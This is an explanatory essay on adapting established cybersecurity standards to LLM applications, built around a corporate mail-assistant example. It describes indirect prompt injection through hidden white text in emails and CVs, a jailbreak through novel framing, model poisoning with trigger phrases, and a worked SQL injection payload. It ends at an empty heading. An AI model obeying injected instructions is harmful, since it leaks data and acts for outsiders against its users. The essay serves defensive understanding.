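# Whether existing cybersecurity standards can serve as the starting point for securing LLM applications

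## What a security standard is and what an LLM application is

Cybersecurity standards are published documents that set out how to protect computer systems and the information they hold. They range from rules for running a security department to checks that a tester can carry out on one web page. Most were developed before the large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Companies now connect LLMs to their mail, files and customer records. An LLM application is software that sends text to an LLM and uses its reply, together with any connected data stores and tools. Many public bodies and industry groups propose to secure these applications by adapting existing standards. How far that can work depends on the standards' assumptions about software.

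The standards share a vocabulary for what they protect. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information. Integrity means that the information stays accurate and complete, and availability means that people can get it when they need it. In *ISO/IEC 27001 Information security management systems*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) illustrates integrity and availability with mishaps that don't require an attacker: an employee deletes a row from a file by mistake, or a company's database goes down and the backup is inadequate.

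### The kinds of standard

Documents called "standards" do different jobs, and an old weakness, SQL injection, helps to tell them apart. SQL is the language programs use to address databases. Suppose an online shop builds its database request by pasting the customer's search term into an SQL command. A customer who types a piece of SQL instead of a product name can then get the database to run it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C dates the technique back nearly thirty years and notes that one innocent-looking field on a web page can let an attacker read or alter the entire database behind it.

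ISO/IEC 27001 is much less detailed than that. It is a management-system standard, which sets out how an organisation should run its security, whatever technology it owns. According to the IEC (2022), which publishes it jointly with ISO, the requirements suit organisations of any type or size, but one that claims conformity may not leave out anything in Clauses 4 to 10. For example, an organisation must work out the risks to its information and decide what to do about each. Security managers use the standard mostly by choice, though customers often make a certificate a condition of doing business. Outside auditors issue the certificates, and companies advertise the standard to their customers, as the insurer VidaCaixa does in its *ISO 27001:2022*. The audit covers how the organisation manages risk, so a certified company can still have a shop page open to SQL injection if it overlooked the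 page or accepted the danger when assessing its risks.

A control catalogue deals more directly with the computer system. A control is a single safeguard, such as logging or a restriction on access, and a catalogue is a list of controls from which an organisation selects. One of the best known is SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It runs to 492 pages and sorts its controls into twenty families, from access control to supply chain risk management. Many controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under control SI-10, on input validation, the organisation names the inputs whose validity it will check. The accompanying explanation, reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *SI-10 Information Input Validation*, lists character set, length, numerical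 range and acceptable values as things to check. The organisation decides what a proper entry looks like and tests each entry against that, including anything typed into the shop's search field.

NIST writes the catalogue under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which makes it responsible for the minimum security requirements of US federal systems. Organisations outside government may use the catalogue voluntarily. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, gives agencies baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls, and guidance on writing overlays, which are published sets of controls selected and adjusted for one kind of system. Private firms encounter the catalogue when they sell to the government. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, fills in the blank in SI-10 by requiring the provider to validate all inputs and document any exceptions,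 according to Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation (M)(H)*. Independent assessors then examine the provider's controls.

A tester still can't learn from SI-10 what to look for in the shop's code. Verification standards provide this as lists of requirements that a tester can check one by one. The standard example for web applications is the *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit community of software-security specialists. Requirement 1.2.5 in version 5.0.0, published in May 2025, covers programs that ask the operating system to run a command. The program must pass any outside value separately from the command, or encode it so that the system cannot read it as part of a command. A database requirement in the older version 4.0.1, which Fluid Attacks quotes, names parameterised queries as a safeguard. These are database requests whose command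 is fixed before any values are supplied, which removes the vulnerability in the online shop because the values can never run as commands.

Developers use ASVS as a checklist when they write and review code, testers as a reference for penetration tests (attacks that the owner has commissioned), and buyers as a baseline for contracts. According to Yardeni (2026), in *What's New in ASVS v5*, the working group tightened the latest version by dropping requirements about architecture and asking whether an application is specifically less secure without each of the rest. Compliance is voluntary, and OWASP certifies nobody, although CREST, an industry body, accredits companies that test against ASVS. OWASP's *監査と認証*, a Japanese edition of the chapter on assessment and certification, says that an ASVS report should summarise every requirement the tester checked, whereas an ordinary penetration test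 reports only failures. OWASP has since issued a counterpart for AI on the same pattern, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*.

The OWASP Top 10 is a much looser kind of guidance, a list of risks that Yardeni classes as an awareness document. Its 2017 edition ranked injection first, and its advice on injection is essentially to keep untrusted data away from any interpreter that might run it. Developers and trainers use the list to learn what goes wrong most often. It has no legal force and gives auditors few specific requirements to check, but binding rules address the same risks. Version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS, the standard that the payment-card industry imposes by contract, required developers to address injection flaws, particularly SQL injection. OWASP also keeps a separate Top 10 for LLM applications.

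Registers of weaknesses and vulnerabilities give everyone the same names for security flaws but don't require anyone to fix them. CWE, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues types of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89). CVE lists individual vulnerabilities in particular products, and CVSS scores their severity from 0 to 10. The 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java component, is CVE-2021-44228 and has a CVSS score of 10. Security teams use the registers to decide what to repair first. Requirements to act come from elsewhere, such as NIST's control SI-5, which requires an organisation to receive security alerts and to carry out official directives within set time frames or report how far it falls short.

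The registers have begun to cover LLMs. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found at least one matching CWE entry for nine of OWASP's ten LLM risks, including CWE-1427, which was written for prompt injection. Misinformation had no equivalent because it comes from the way a model generates text, not from a mistake in building the software. The matches are the researchers' judgement, and several pair an LLM risk with a CWE entry written for conventional programs.

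### One request through a mail assistant

A company might give its staff a mail assistant that reads the employee's inbox, searches the company's internal documents and can send mail. An employee might ask it to summarise the new messages and answer a supplier's question about delivery dates. Before the model processes the request, the application collects text from several places.

| Text | Who wrote it | In this request |
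|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The application's developer | Help staff with their mail; never send internal documents outside the company |
| User text | The employee | Summarise the new mail and answer the supplier |
| Retrieved documents | Mostly colleagues | The current delivery schedule |
| Incoming mail | Anyone who has the address | The supplier's question, a newsletter, a job application |

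The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the application places ahead of the other text. To find the delivery schedule, the application typically uses a second, smaller model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A database then returns the passages closest to the request. These supporting parts have their own weaknesses. Singh and colleagues describe a case in which someone who intercepts the search queries can reconstruct personal data from the numbers without attacking the LLM itself.

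The application now joins everything into a single text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It may put labels around each part to show where the mail begins and ends, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the step until the reply is complete. David C writes that, as a result, there is no "data" and no "instruction" inside the model, only the next token. Many applications pick tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce different replies.

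Some replies are plain text for the employee, such as the summary. Others are tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text that name a tool and give its inputs. To email the supplier, the model writes a tool call that names the mail tool and gives the supplier's address, a subject line and a message. Ordinary code, not the model, then passes the message to the mail server, using whatever permissions the company has given the assistant. The application adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again, and one request may go through this loop many times.

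### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. The name dates from 2022. In the direct form, the user types the text. For example, an employee might tell the mail assistant to disregard its rules and forward a confidential contract to a private address. The company at least knows who typed the text, because the employee has logged in.

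In the indirect form, the text arrives inside content the model is asked to process. Someone outside the company emails the employee and includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to find the current price list and send it to an outside address. The employee sees a harmless enquiry and asks for a summary. The hidden line enters the sequence with everything else, and if the model follows it, the reply contains a tool call that sends the price list out of the company. The sender needs no password or access to the assistant. David C describes a similar attack on a recruiting system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application for interview. Such emails and CVs are untrusted content, meaning text that reaches the model from a party with no authority to instruct it. Because the model reads that text and its instructions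 as one sequence, checking inputs doesn't solve the problem as parameterised queries do for SQL injection.

The leaked price list is a loss of confidentiality, but text injected the same way can also harm integrity and availability. An injected line that gets the assistant to send a supplier false delivery dates in the employee's name harms integrity. Another could start an endless series of document searches and make the assistant unavailable to everyone else.

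A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse. The maker is the company that trained the model, while the mail assistant's developer wrote the system prompt. For example, the employee might ask the assistant for working malicious software, be refused, and then get the code by presenting the request as a scene from a novel. A single message can be both an injection and a jailbreak, as when an outsider's mail uses a jailbreak to get past a refusal. But many injections need no jailbreak, because they request something a model's training wouldn't normally forbid, such as sending a price list by mail, and the danger is that an outsider made the request.

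### What standards assume about software

ISO, NIST and OWASP built the older standards around conventional programs. Singh and colleagues observe that surveys of traditional web security generally assume deterministic processing, in which the same input always leads to the same result, and clear boundaries between what a system trusts and what it doesn't. Requirements like those above rest on similar assumptions, mostly without stating them. Five matter for LLM applications:

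1. Commands can be told from data, so a program can stop a value that a stranger supplies from ever running as a command.
2. Somebody can specify correct output in advance, and a check can reject whatever does not fit.
3. A component does only what its code says, which lets a reviewer work out its possible actions by reading the code.
4. A test result repeats: an attack that fails today will fail tomorrow against the same version of the software.
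5. A flaw can be patched, after which the same attack no longer works.

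## Why start from existing standards, and which controls carry over

An LLM puts all five assumptions under strain, yet many of the bodies that write guidance for LLM applications still begin with the older standards. Four premises support that choice:

1. Most of an LLM application is ordinary software.
2. It holds the kinds of assets that companies already protect.
3. Auditors, staff and contracts already use the existing standards.
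4. A new scheme would take years to establish.

### The case for starting there

The mail assistant supports the first premise. Besides the model, it has a login page, a connection to the mail server, a document database and code that carries out tool calls, all of which are conventional software. Reports of security flaws also support the premise. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 security advisories from the code-sharing site GitHub, each of which describes a flaw in a named software package and mentions something related to LLMs. Code injection was the most common type of flaw, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. Deserialisation turns stored data back into working program objects, and malicious data can exploit this step to run code. The study found no type of coding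 flaw specific to LLMs.

That result partly reflects the purpose of an advisory, which is to record a defect in a package. An advisory is poorly suited to describing an assistant whose code works as written but whose model follows instructions in a stranger's email. The researchers also labelled a random sample of 100 advisories with the risks on OWASP's list for LLM applications. Supply-chain risk applied to 44 of them, excessive agency (giving a model too much freedom to act) to 20, and prompt injection to 18. More than one risk applied to 37. The code defect could therefore be of a type known for decades even when the attacker reached it through the model, and the advisory's standard fields did not record that route.

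The second premise needs only a small amendment. The company still wants to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a competitor obtains its price list, the loss is the same whether the list leaked through SQL injection or through instructions hidden in white text in an email. An LLM application also adds some assets to protect, such as the system prompt, the numerical index of the documents and sometimes the model file.

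There is good evidence for the third. *From COBIT to ISO 42001* (McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of ISO 27001 certifications worldwide at over 40,000. It also reports that supporters of such frameworks say they raise awareness, give the industry a common language and record agreed good practice, but do not ensure security. A security team can use that common language to divide up the work on a new system. The US research organisation RAND, for example, lists 23 controls for companies that build AI into internal products. Most of them, such as firewalls, encryption, vulnerability scans and an inventory of what is in use, would look familiar to anyone who runs a web service.

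The fourth premise is harder to test. Writing a list of risks such as OWASP's doesn't take long, but developing test methods, training assessors and getting the list into contracts takes much longer. This is one reason even the newest documents borrow an established form. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for AI, so companies and auditors can approach it much as they approach ISO/IEC 27001.

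Together the premises make a good case for applying existing standards to the ordinary parts of the application, but they don't show that a control still works when its input is free text.

### False assurance and broken assumptions

Sceptics worry that a familiar checklist will persuade people that they have dealt with an unfamiliar problem. Under NIST's control SI-10, the company could require incoming mail to use a permitted character set and stay below a maximum length. The email with the hidden instruction would pass both checks, and the assessor would record that the company validates its inputs. RAND's list could mislead readers in the same way, because it recommends "strict input validation" against both broken authorisation and prompt injection and says that the control ensures harmful inputs are detected, which no filter for natural language can guarantee.

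Conventional security frameworks had critics before LLMs arrived. McIntosh and colleagues cite a series of studies that found little empirical evidence that the frameworks improve security. Other critics in their review object that the frameworks classify controls in detail when an organisation needs advice on its own risks. If these complaints are right, a company that extends its framework to an LLM application is relying on benefits that nobody has measured well.

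The other objection is that LLMs are incompatible with good security practice, however carefully a company adapts the checklist. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, the legal scholar Ludvigsen (2025) argues this about developers who use LLMs to design and deploy security infrastructure. Security engineering favours predictable components, but an LLM gives statistically likely answers. Ludvigsen contrasts LLMs with symbolic AI, which answers only within rules its programmers wrote, and argues that the weaknesses of LLMs put them in conflict with security duties in EU law. Both kinds of AI have trouble meeting basic requirements for traceability, the ability to establish afterwards how a system reached a result.

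Part of this argument is out of date. Ludvigsen cites studies of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023 to support the claim that LLMs can write only simple code, and coding models have improved enormously since then. The point about traceability doesn't depend on those studies. Ludvigsen also proposes less drastic remedies than the title suggests, which are to surround the model with secondary systems, go beyond the legal minimum, and in some situations not use an LLM.

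Those secondary systems are mostly ordinary software, so defenders of the standards can reply that the old checks are still needed. A company that dropped them because they can't stop prompt injection would still have the injection and deserialisation flaws that Shifat and colleagues counted. The sceptics' objections are a reason not to treat a completed checklist as a verdict on the whole application. An assessor can avoid doing so by recording the scope of each result, for instance that input validation covers the search field and the date picker but doesn't protect against instructions in the text of emails.

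The two sides therefore agree on more than it seems, and differ mainly over whether the people who buy software and sign contracts will read such a qualification. These works argue for their answers but don't measure how people use audit reports.

### How ready the frameworks looked in 2024

McIntosh and colleagues made one of the first academic attempts to score established frameworks for LLMs. They examined ISO/IEC 27001, the new ISO/IEC 42001, a draft of version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and COBIT 2019, a framework for governing a company's information technology. They gave each framework a pass or fail in seven areas, such as incident response and data protection, for how well it handled LLM-related risks. The NIST draft passed in one area, COBIT and ISO/IEC 27001 in two each, and ISO/IEC 42001 in four. The frameworks scored higher, from five to seven out of seven, on whether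 they left room for a company to benefit from LLMs.

The lead author made the initial assessment, and the team then used ChatGPT-4 and Claude to check it. If either model's output contradicted the assessment, the team restarted the analysis. Two outside experts reviewed whatever passed both checks. Repeating the analysis until it passes is a doubtful way to remove bias, because it also removes conclusions that don't match the models' output. The team also applied its pass mark unevenly. It passed ISO/IEC 27001 on security training while noting that the standard's provisions give no explicit directions on LLM risks.

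The choice of risks limits the study more than the scoring does. The scoring guide covers misleading content, bias, data leakage, outdated training data and several other problems, mostly ones that arise when a company uses an LLM in its own security and compliance work. It has no row for prompt injection. Although the low scores are good evidence that the documents said little about LLMs in early 2024, they are therefore a weak basis for judging whether a mail assistant built to those standards would resist an attack.

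### Old weaknesses behind new risks

Singh and colleagues had much more research to draw on when they published their survey in September 2026. They narrowed 1,050 articles to 105 studies. To match OWASP's LLM risks with CWE entries, they compared how the attacker's influence enters the system, how the system processes it, which security boundary fails and what results. The last column below gives the main gap they see in current defences.

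| OWASP risk, 2025 | Matching CWE entries | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | 79 cross-site scripting; 89 SQL injection; 94 code injection; 77 command injection; 1427 LLM prompt construction | Separating instructions from data |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | 200 exposure of sensitive information | Detecting leaks while the application runs |
| LLM03 Supply chain | 829 functionality from an untrusted source; 494 code download without an integrity check | Verifying models, datasets, plugins and retrieved documents from end to end |
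| LLM04 Data and model poisoning | 345 insufficient verification of data authenticity; 347 improper verification of a signature | Finding subtle poisoning in large datasets |
| LLM05 Improper output handling | 116 improper encoding of output; 502 deserialisation of untrusted data | Keeping output from turning directly into actions |
| LLM06 Excessive agency | 862 missing authorisation; 306 missing authentication | Holding agents to narrowly defined capabilities |
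| LLM07 System prompt leakage | 200 exposure of sensitive information | Protecting policies from extraction by repeated questions |
| LLM08 Vector and embedding weaknesses | 203 observable discrepancy; 208 observable timing discrepancy | Private search, and audits of the stored numbers |
| LLM09 Misinformation | None | Evaluating factual accuracy reliably |
| LLM10 Unbounded consumption | 400 uncontrolled resource consumption; 834 excessive iteration | Detecting abuse by its cost |

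A match in the table means that two problems are similar, but the same control may not fix both. Improper output handling closely matches cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a script in another visitor's browser. The page's developer prevents this with output encoding, which rewrites the text so that the browser treats it as data, and the same fix works when the text came from a model. SQL injection and prompt injection also match on all four points, since in both cases the system acts on untrusted text as a command, but parameterised queries solve only SQL injection. A security manager who uses the table to choose controls therefore has to check whether the old control still works for each row.

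The advisories on GitHub allow a partial check of the matching. Singh and colleagues pair excessive agency with missing authorisation and missing authentication, but Shifat and colleagues found that injection flaws were the most common coding flaws accompanying that risk in practice. Both can be right, because an assistant with too many permissions does the most damage when someone can also inject a command. Still, the difference shows how much a mapping depends on whether researchers reason from definitions or count reported cases.

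Singh and colleagues conclude that existing defences and standards are necessary but not sufficient. They found some defence for each of the ten risks, but the same shortcomings recurred: weak separation of instructions from data, output that leads directly to action, loose governance of agents and poor detection of leaks during use. The claim that existing defences are insufficient is well supported, because a few successful attacks on defended systems are enough to establish it. The claim that they are necessary has weaker support, because the survey reviews other people's work and doesn't compare applications built with and without the standard controls. One author classified all 105 studies, with a second pass to check, and some of the studies had not been peer reviewed.

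Their criticisms of particular documents are less convincing. They fault OWASP for limited treatment of manipulation through natural language, and CWE for thin coverage of prompt-level weaknesses. The first criticism is fair for OWASP's older web application material, but OWASP's LLM list ranks prompt injection first. CWE also now has an entry for prompt injection, as their own table shows.

### Secrets, interfaces and model files

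The mail assistant needs its own credentials, including a key for the model provider's service and a token that lets it read and send mail. Anyone who steals the token can read the inbox without using the model. The usual safeguards apply without change. RAND recommends encryption and access controls for keys and certificates, a separate token for each application, and encrypted traffic between the model and the programs around it. Firewalls and secure server settings protect the assistant's interfaces as they would any other web service.

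The protection ends when a secret enters the model's input. If the developer writes the mail server's password into the system prompt, the model can repeat it to a user who asks in the right way. Singh and colleagues describe a bank's chatbot whose hidden instructions contain internal routes and account rules, which an attacker extracts bit by bit through repeated questions. They advise developers to keep sensitive settings in protected storage outside the prompt. The mail assistant can easily do this, because the code that carries out a tool call can fetch the password itself without giving it to the model.

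Interfaces can also leak data through the model even when the prompt contains no secrets. Web servers often send more data than the page displays. In another of the survey's examples, a shop's server gives its assistant session identifiers and internal customer numbers along with each order, and someone gets them by asking for the order's technical details. The shop can prevent this without a new kind of control by having its server send the assistant only the fields that a customer may see.

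None of this stops the email with the white text, because the assistant uses its own valid token to send the price list. Least privilege limits that damage by giving each component only the permissions its task needs.

A company that runs its own model must also protect the model file, which contains the weights, the numbers that training produced. RAND recommends putting a software interface between users and the weights to prevent illegitimate copying. This protects the file better than the model's abilities, because a user with ordinary access can send many questions and use the replies to build an imitation. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for models that companies rent over the internet, OWASP's unbounded consumption category includes this kind of replication.

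File permissions don't control what the model has memorised, either. If the company trains its model on staff mail, the model may reproduce a passage for an employee who isn't allowed to open the original. Developers can remove personal details before training, or add measured noise during training so that no single record leaves a clear trace. Singh and colleagues report that such measures often make the model perform worse and sometimes leave memorised information in place.

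### Supply-chain checks

The assistant depends on software libraries, a model from an outside vendor and perhaps a ready-made chat window. Ordinary supply-chain controls work well for the libraries: the company lists the components, scans them for known flaws and installs updates from a trusted source. One of the advisories in the GitHub study concerned unsafe deserialisation in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A scan can flag the affected version of vLLM just as it would flag a vulnerable version of Log4j, because the check doesn't depend on what the model does.

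The main tool for the model file is the hash, a short value that a program calculates from a file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash. The publisher calculates the hash and signs it with a private key. The company calculates the hash of the file it downloaded, compares it with the publisher's, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it.

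Many companies can't do even this much. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no widely adopted standard for signing models and that many models reach users without an integrity check. An attacker who steals the signing key can also make a false file look genuine.

A valid signature still proves nothing about the model's training data. Someone might have planted examples that make the model behave badly when a certain phrase appears in its input. The publisher would then sign the poisoned model in good faith, and the hash would match. Batzolis and colleagues distinguish several ways to poison a model. For example, people who prepare example conversations can insert harmful instructions, and people who rank the model's answers can corrupt the rankings that teach it which behaviour to prefer. Both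 attacks happen before signing, and the researchers judge that later controls alone can seldom repair the damage.

The company may also alter the model after checking it. To save memory, engineers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with less precision. A model that behaves well at full precision can behave differently once quantised. The quantised file also has a new hash, so the publisher's signature no longer covers it. The company needs to test and sign its own version.

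An AI bill of materials, which lists a model's components and origins, helps with some of these problems. It can show the company which datasets and earlier models went into the one it uses. Its value depends on who wrote it, because a supplier can forge it, and a very detailed list can help attackers choose targets. Customers are also least likely to see records about training. When Batzolis and colleagues sorted the provisions of NIST's AI risk framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, those that produce evidence, such as logs and reports, clustered around distribution and use. Decisions about data and training came earlier, where regulators have the least visibility. The researchers based this finding on their reading of the texts and did not measure what companies disclose.

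The supply chain also includes plain text. Some agents accept third-party "skills", packages that include written instructions for doing a task. Singh and colleagues cite work in which attackers hid malicious logic in the code examples in such instructions, which the agent then copied and ran. A scanner that inspects only the executable parts of a package would have missed the attack. The documents the mail assistant retrieves pose a similar problem, since a changed paragraph can alter the assistant's answers for months without any change to its software.

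### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how many requests one user can send in a given period. RAND includes it among the controls for both internal and external products. For the mail assistant, it stops the simplest abuse, a script that sends requests as fast as it can. It works less well as a limit on cost, because summarizing a short email and comparing every supplier contract since 2020 each count as one request, even though the comparison sets off dozens of searches and calls to the model.

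For example, suppose the company allows each user 60 requests an hour and a typical request uses 2,000 tokens. It expects each user to consume at most 120,000 tokens an hour. A user who makes each request consume 100,000 tokens can use six million tokens an hour without exceeding the limit. If the company pays its model provider by the token, the bill for that user is roughly fifty times what it planned for.

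Singh and colleagues call an attack on this weakness economic denial of service. They suggest supplementing rate limits with token caps, computing resource limits and cost monitoring. A cap on tool calls per request would also help the mail assistant. These measures don't distinguish an attacker from an employee with a big job, so a cap strict enough to stop an attacker will sometimes interrupt an employee's work.

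The same survey cites delays amplified by up to 280 times. This figure comes from *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) and measures how long other users of a shared server wait for the first token of their replies, not the extra resources one request uses. The paper's attack made this wait 20 to 280 times as long as earlier attacks did, and up to 75 to 742 times as long as in normal use. After the first token, the rest of a reply arrived only 1.5 to 4 times as slowly as under the earlier attacks.

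Those earlier attacks tried to make the model write extremely long answers, but they did little harm to other users. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were malicious, other users waited only about 3 to 6 per cent longer for a first token, because the server admits a new request whenever a running one finishes. A company that runs its own server therefore has to monitor the memory its users share as well as the number and length of their requests. A company that rents a model leaves that monitoring to its provider, though it still pays for the tokens.

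Research seems to have neglected resource abuse. *From Models to Services* notes that OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, all list it as a risk, but none of the defences examined in the review addresses it. For now, companies have to borrow protections from ordinary web service operations, as Singh and colleagues do with token caps and cost monitoring.

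### Logging

A conventional application log would show that an employee asked the mail assistant for a summary at 9:14 and that the assistant sent an email at 9:15, but this isn't enough to explain how the price list left the company. The investigator also needs the model's version, its reply, every tool call and all the text it received, including the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the incoming mail with its hidden line. RAND recommends logging all inputs and outputs in a form that reveals tampering. One way is to store in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that deleting or editing an entry breaks the chain.

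Such a log is also a second copy of the company's most sensitive correspondence. A personnel file may be open to three people, but once the assistant has used it to answer a question, its contents are also in a log that the whole technical team can read. If the company deletes the original, the copy remains. The log therefore needs access restrictions at least as strict as those on its most confidential source, and its entries need a deletion date.

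Removing sensitive details before storage reduces the danger but destroys evidence. For instance, a filter that strips out unusual formatting might delete the white text that caused the incident. The company could keep an edited log for daily monitoring and a complete one that only investigators may open, but it would then have to run two systems.

Searchable logs can also expose credentials. Singh and colleagues describe a support service that turns chat transcripts and session records into embeddings, numbers like those in the mail assistant's document index. If the records contain password-reset links or session identifiers, someone with access to the search function may be able to recover them from the embeddings. Removing live credentials before indexing the records is safer.

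Even a complete log shows only that the hidden line came in and a tool call went out, not why the model followed this line when it had ignored a similar one the day before. Running the same text again may produce a different reply. Ludvigsen's complaint about traceability applies fully here. The company can reconstruct the sequence of events, which is enough for most investigations, but it can't identify the rule that produced the decision.

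### Incident response

An incident-response plan sets out who receives the report when something goes wrong, who may shut a system down, and who informs customers. All of this carries over to LLM applications. When the company learns that its price list has gone to an outsider, it can withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail and leave the summaries running. It can also search the logs for the same hidden text in other inboxes and tell the people affected. Practising the plan is as useful for an LLM application as for any other system.

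Detection needs more adjustment. Many alarms look for signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a series of wrong passwords. They would have missed the price-list case, in which the employee logged in properly, the assistant used its own token and the mail server accepted a normal message. Batzolis and colleagues note that perimeter controls also don't stop users who manipulate an assistant on purpose, because those users hold valid credentials and work within the permitted interface. Useful alarms for the mail assistant would look at behaviour, such as a message sent to an address that appears nowhere in the employee's correspondence, straight after the assistant has read mail from outside.

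People notice things that alarms miss. RAND recommends giving users a clear way to report harmful outputs and offering a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find and disclose jailbreaks. An employee who finds a strange email in the sent folder should know whom to call. The staff who take the call need to recognise the report as a security incident, since "the assistant did something odd" sounds like a complaint about quality.

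Cleaning up after an attack is harder than in a conventional system. Deleting the malicious email from the inbox may leave a copy in the document index, where the assistant could retrieve it again, so the team has to trace the text through every store the assistant reads. If the model itself was trained on poisoned data, the company can go back to a version from before the poisoning. If the model comes from an outside supplier, the company may be unable to find out whether an earlier version predates the poisoning.

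## Input validation when instructions and data share one text

Input validation loses more of its effectiveness than any other older control when a model reads the input. A database can keep untrusted text from running as a command, whatever the text contains. Nobody has found a way to give the mail assistant the same protection against instructions in an email.

### How a parameterised query works

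Take the online shop whose program pastes the customer's search term into an SQL command. When a customer types "kettle", the database receives this:

```
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = 'kettle'
```

The quotation marks are the only sign of where the search term starts and stops. An attacker can exploit that by typing a term with a quotation mark in it:

```
' UNION SELECT email, password FROM customers --
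```

The program pastes this in as before, and the database receives:

```
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = '' UNION SELECT email, password FROM customers --'
```

The attacker's quotation mark closes the search term early, so the first query looks for a product with no name. UNION appends the results of a second query, so the page lists customers' email addresses and passwords instead of kettles. The two dashes turn the leftover quotation mark into a comment, which the database skips.

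Under a control such as NIST's SI-10, the shop could reject search terms that contain quotation marks. It would then also reject a customer looking for "baker's scales". A parameterised query avoids the problem. The program first sends the command alone, with a placeholder where the search term belongs:

```
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = ?
```

The database first parses this command, which compares each name in the products table with one value. The program supplies the search term separately, and the database uses it only after parsing is finished, so no part of the term is read as a command. The database compares the whole string, including the quotation mark, the UNION and the dashes, with the product names, finds no match and returns an empty list.

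Parameterized queries aren't strictly validation, because nothing inspects the value. They therefore protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and a reviewer can confirm the protection by reading the code. The one gap is that a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name, so if customers can choose how to sort the results, the program has to check their choice against a list of allowed columns. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

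### The same steps in the mail assistant

The mail assistant also combines a developer's text with a stranger's.

| | Shop with a parameterised query | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's part | Command with a placeholder | System prompt |
| Stranger's part | Search term | Text of an email |
| How the parts arrive | Separately, the command first | Joined in one sequence of tokens |
| Fixed before the stranger's part has any effect | The operation the database will carry out | The tools available, but not which ones the model will call |
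| Worst result of a hostile text | The search finds nothing | The model calls a tool for the attacker |

The difference that matters is in the fourth row. The model calculates each token of its reply from everything in the sequence, including the email. No earlier stage fixes the task and limits the email to filling a gap.

Developers can copy some of the database's precautions. Many models reserve special tokens to mark where each party's text begins, and an application can strip these from incoming mail so that a sender can't forge them. An older SQL defence similarly altered quotation marks in the search term so that they no longer closed it. But even genuine tokens only make some replies more likely, whereas quotation marks determine how a database parses a command.

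Ordinary validation can also remove text that the employee can't see, such as the line in white, before the email reaches the model. But the attacker can then send the same line in black, at the bottom of a long email that the employee won't read to the end.

### Whether the limit is permanent

The NCSC published David C's argument in December 2025 to warn security professionals who expect prompt injection to have a fix like the one for SQL injection. Parameterised queries work because a database already handles commands and values differently, and the queries enforce that difference. An LLM has no such difference to enforce. Filters, markers and special training are attempts to add one from outside, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection. A company should treat prompt injection as a residual risk,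 one that remains after it has applied its controls. If it can't accept that risk, an LLM may be unsuitable for the task.

David C's post recommends some of the available defences as ways to make attacks harder. Its warnings concern filters that block known attack phrases and products that promise to stop prompt injection altogether. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* overstates his claim when it reports him as arguing that the available defences are "doomed to failure". According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI came to a similar view in the same month, when it admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

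Neither statement is a proof, so it remains open whether the weakness belongs to today's models or to any system that does this kind of work. The history of the telephone suggests that a better design could help. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) recall that early networks sent control tones down the same wire as callers' voices. Hobbyists imitated the tones to make free long-distance calls, until telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. An LLM with a separate channel for instructions would follow only those that arrived there, but the researchers see no straightforward way to build one with current architectures.

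Even that model wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the supplier's email says, "We have moved, so please send the confirmation to our new address." The model would identify the sentence as coming from outside, but it would still have to decide whether to act on it, because the employee asked it to answer the supplier, and a good answer takes the supplier's wishes into account. Using the new address is good service if the supplier wrote the email, but it sends a document to a thief if a fraudster did. Human clerks fall for this trick too, and no marker in the text could show a clerk or a model whether the email is genuine.

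Part of this limit comes from current models, which don't reliably track who wrote what, and future models may do better. The rest comes from the task itself. A shop loses nothing when search terms can never change what its database does. An assistant would be safe in the same way if nothing in an email could affect its actions, but then it couldn't do much with the email. Developers can choose such restrictions for the riskiest actions, which is a form of access control.

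### The comparison with memory safety

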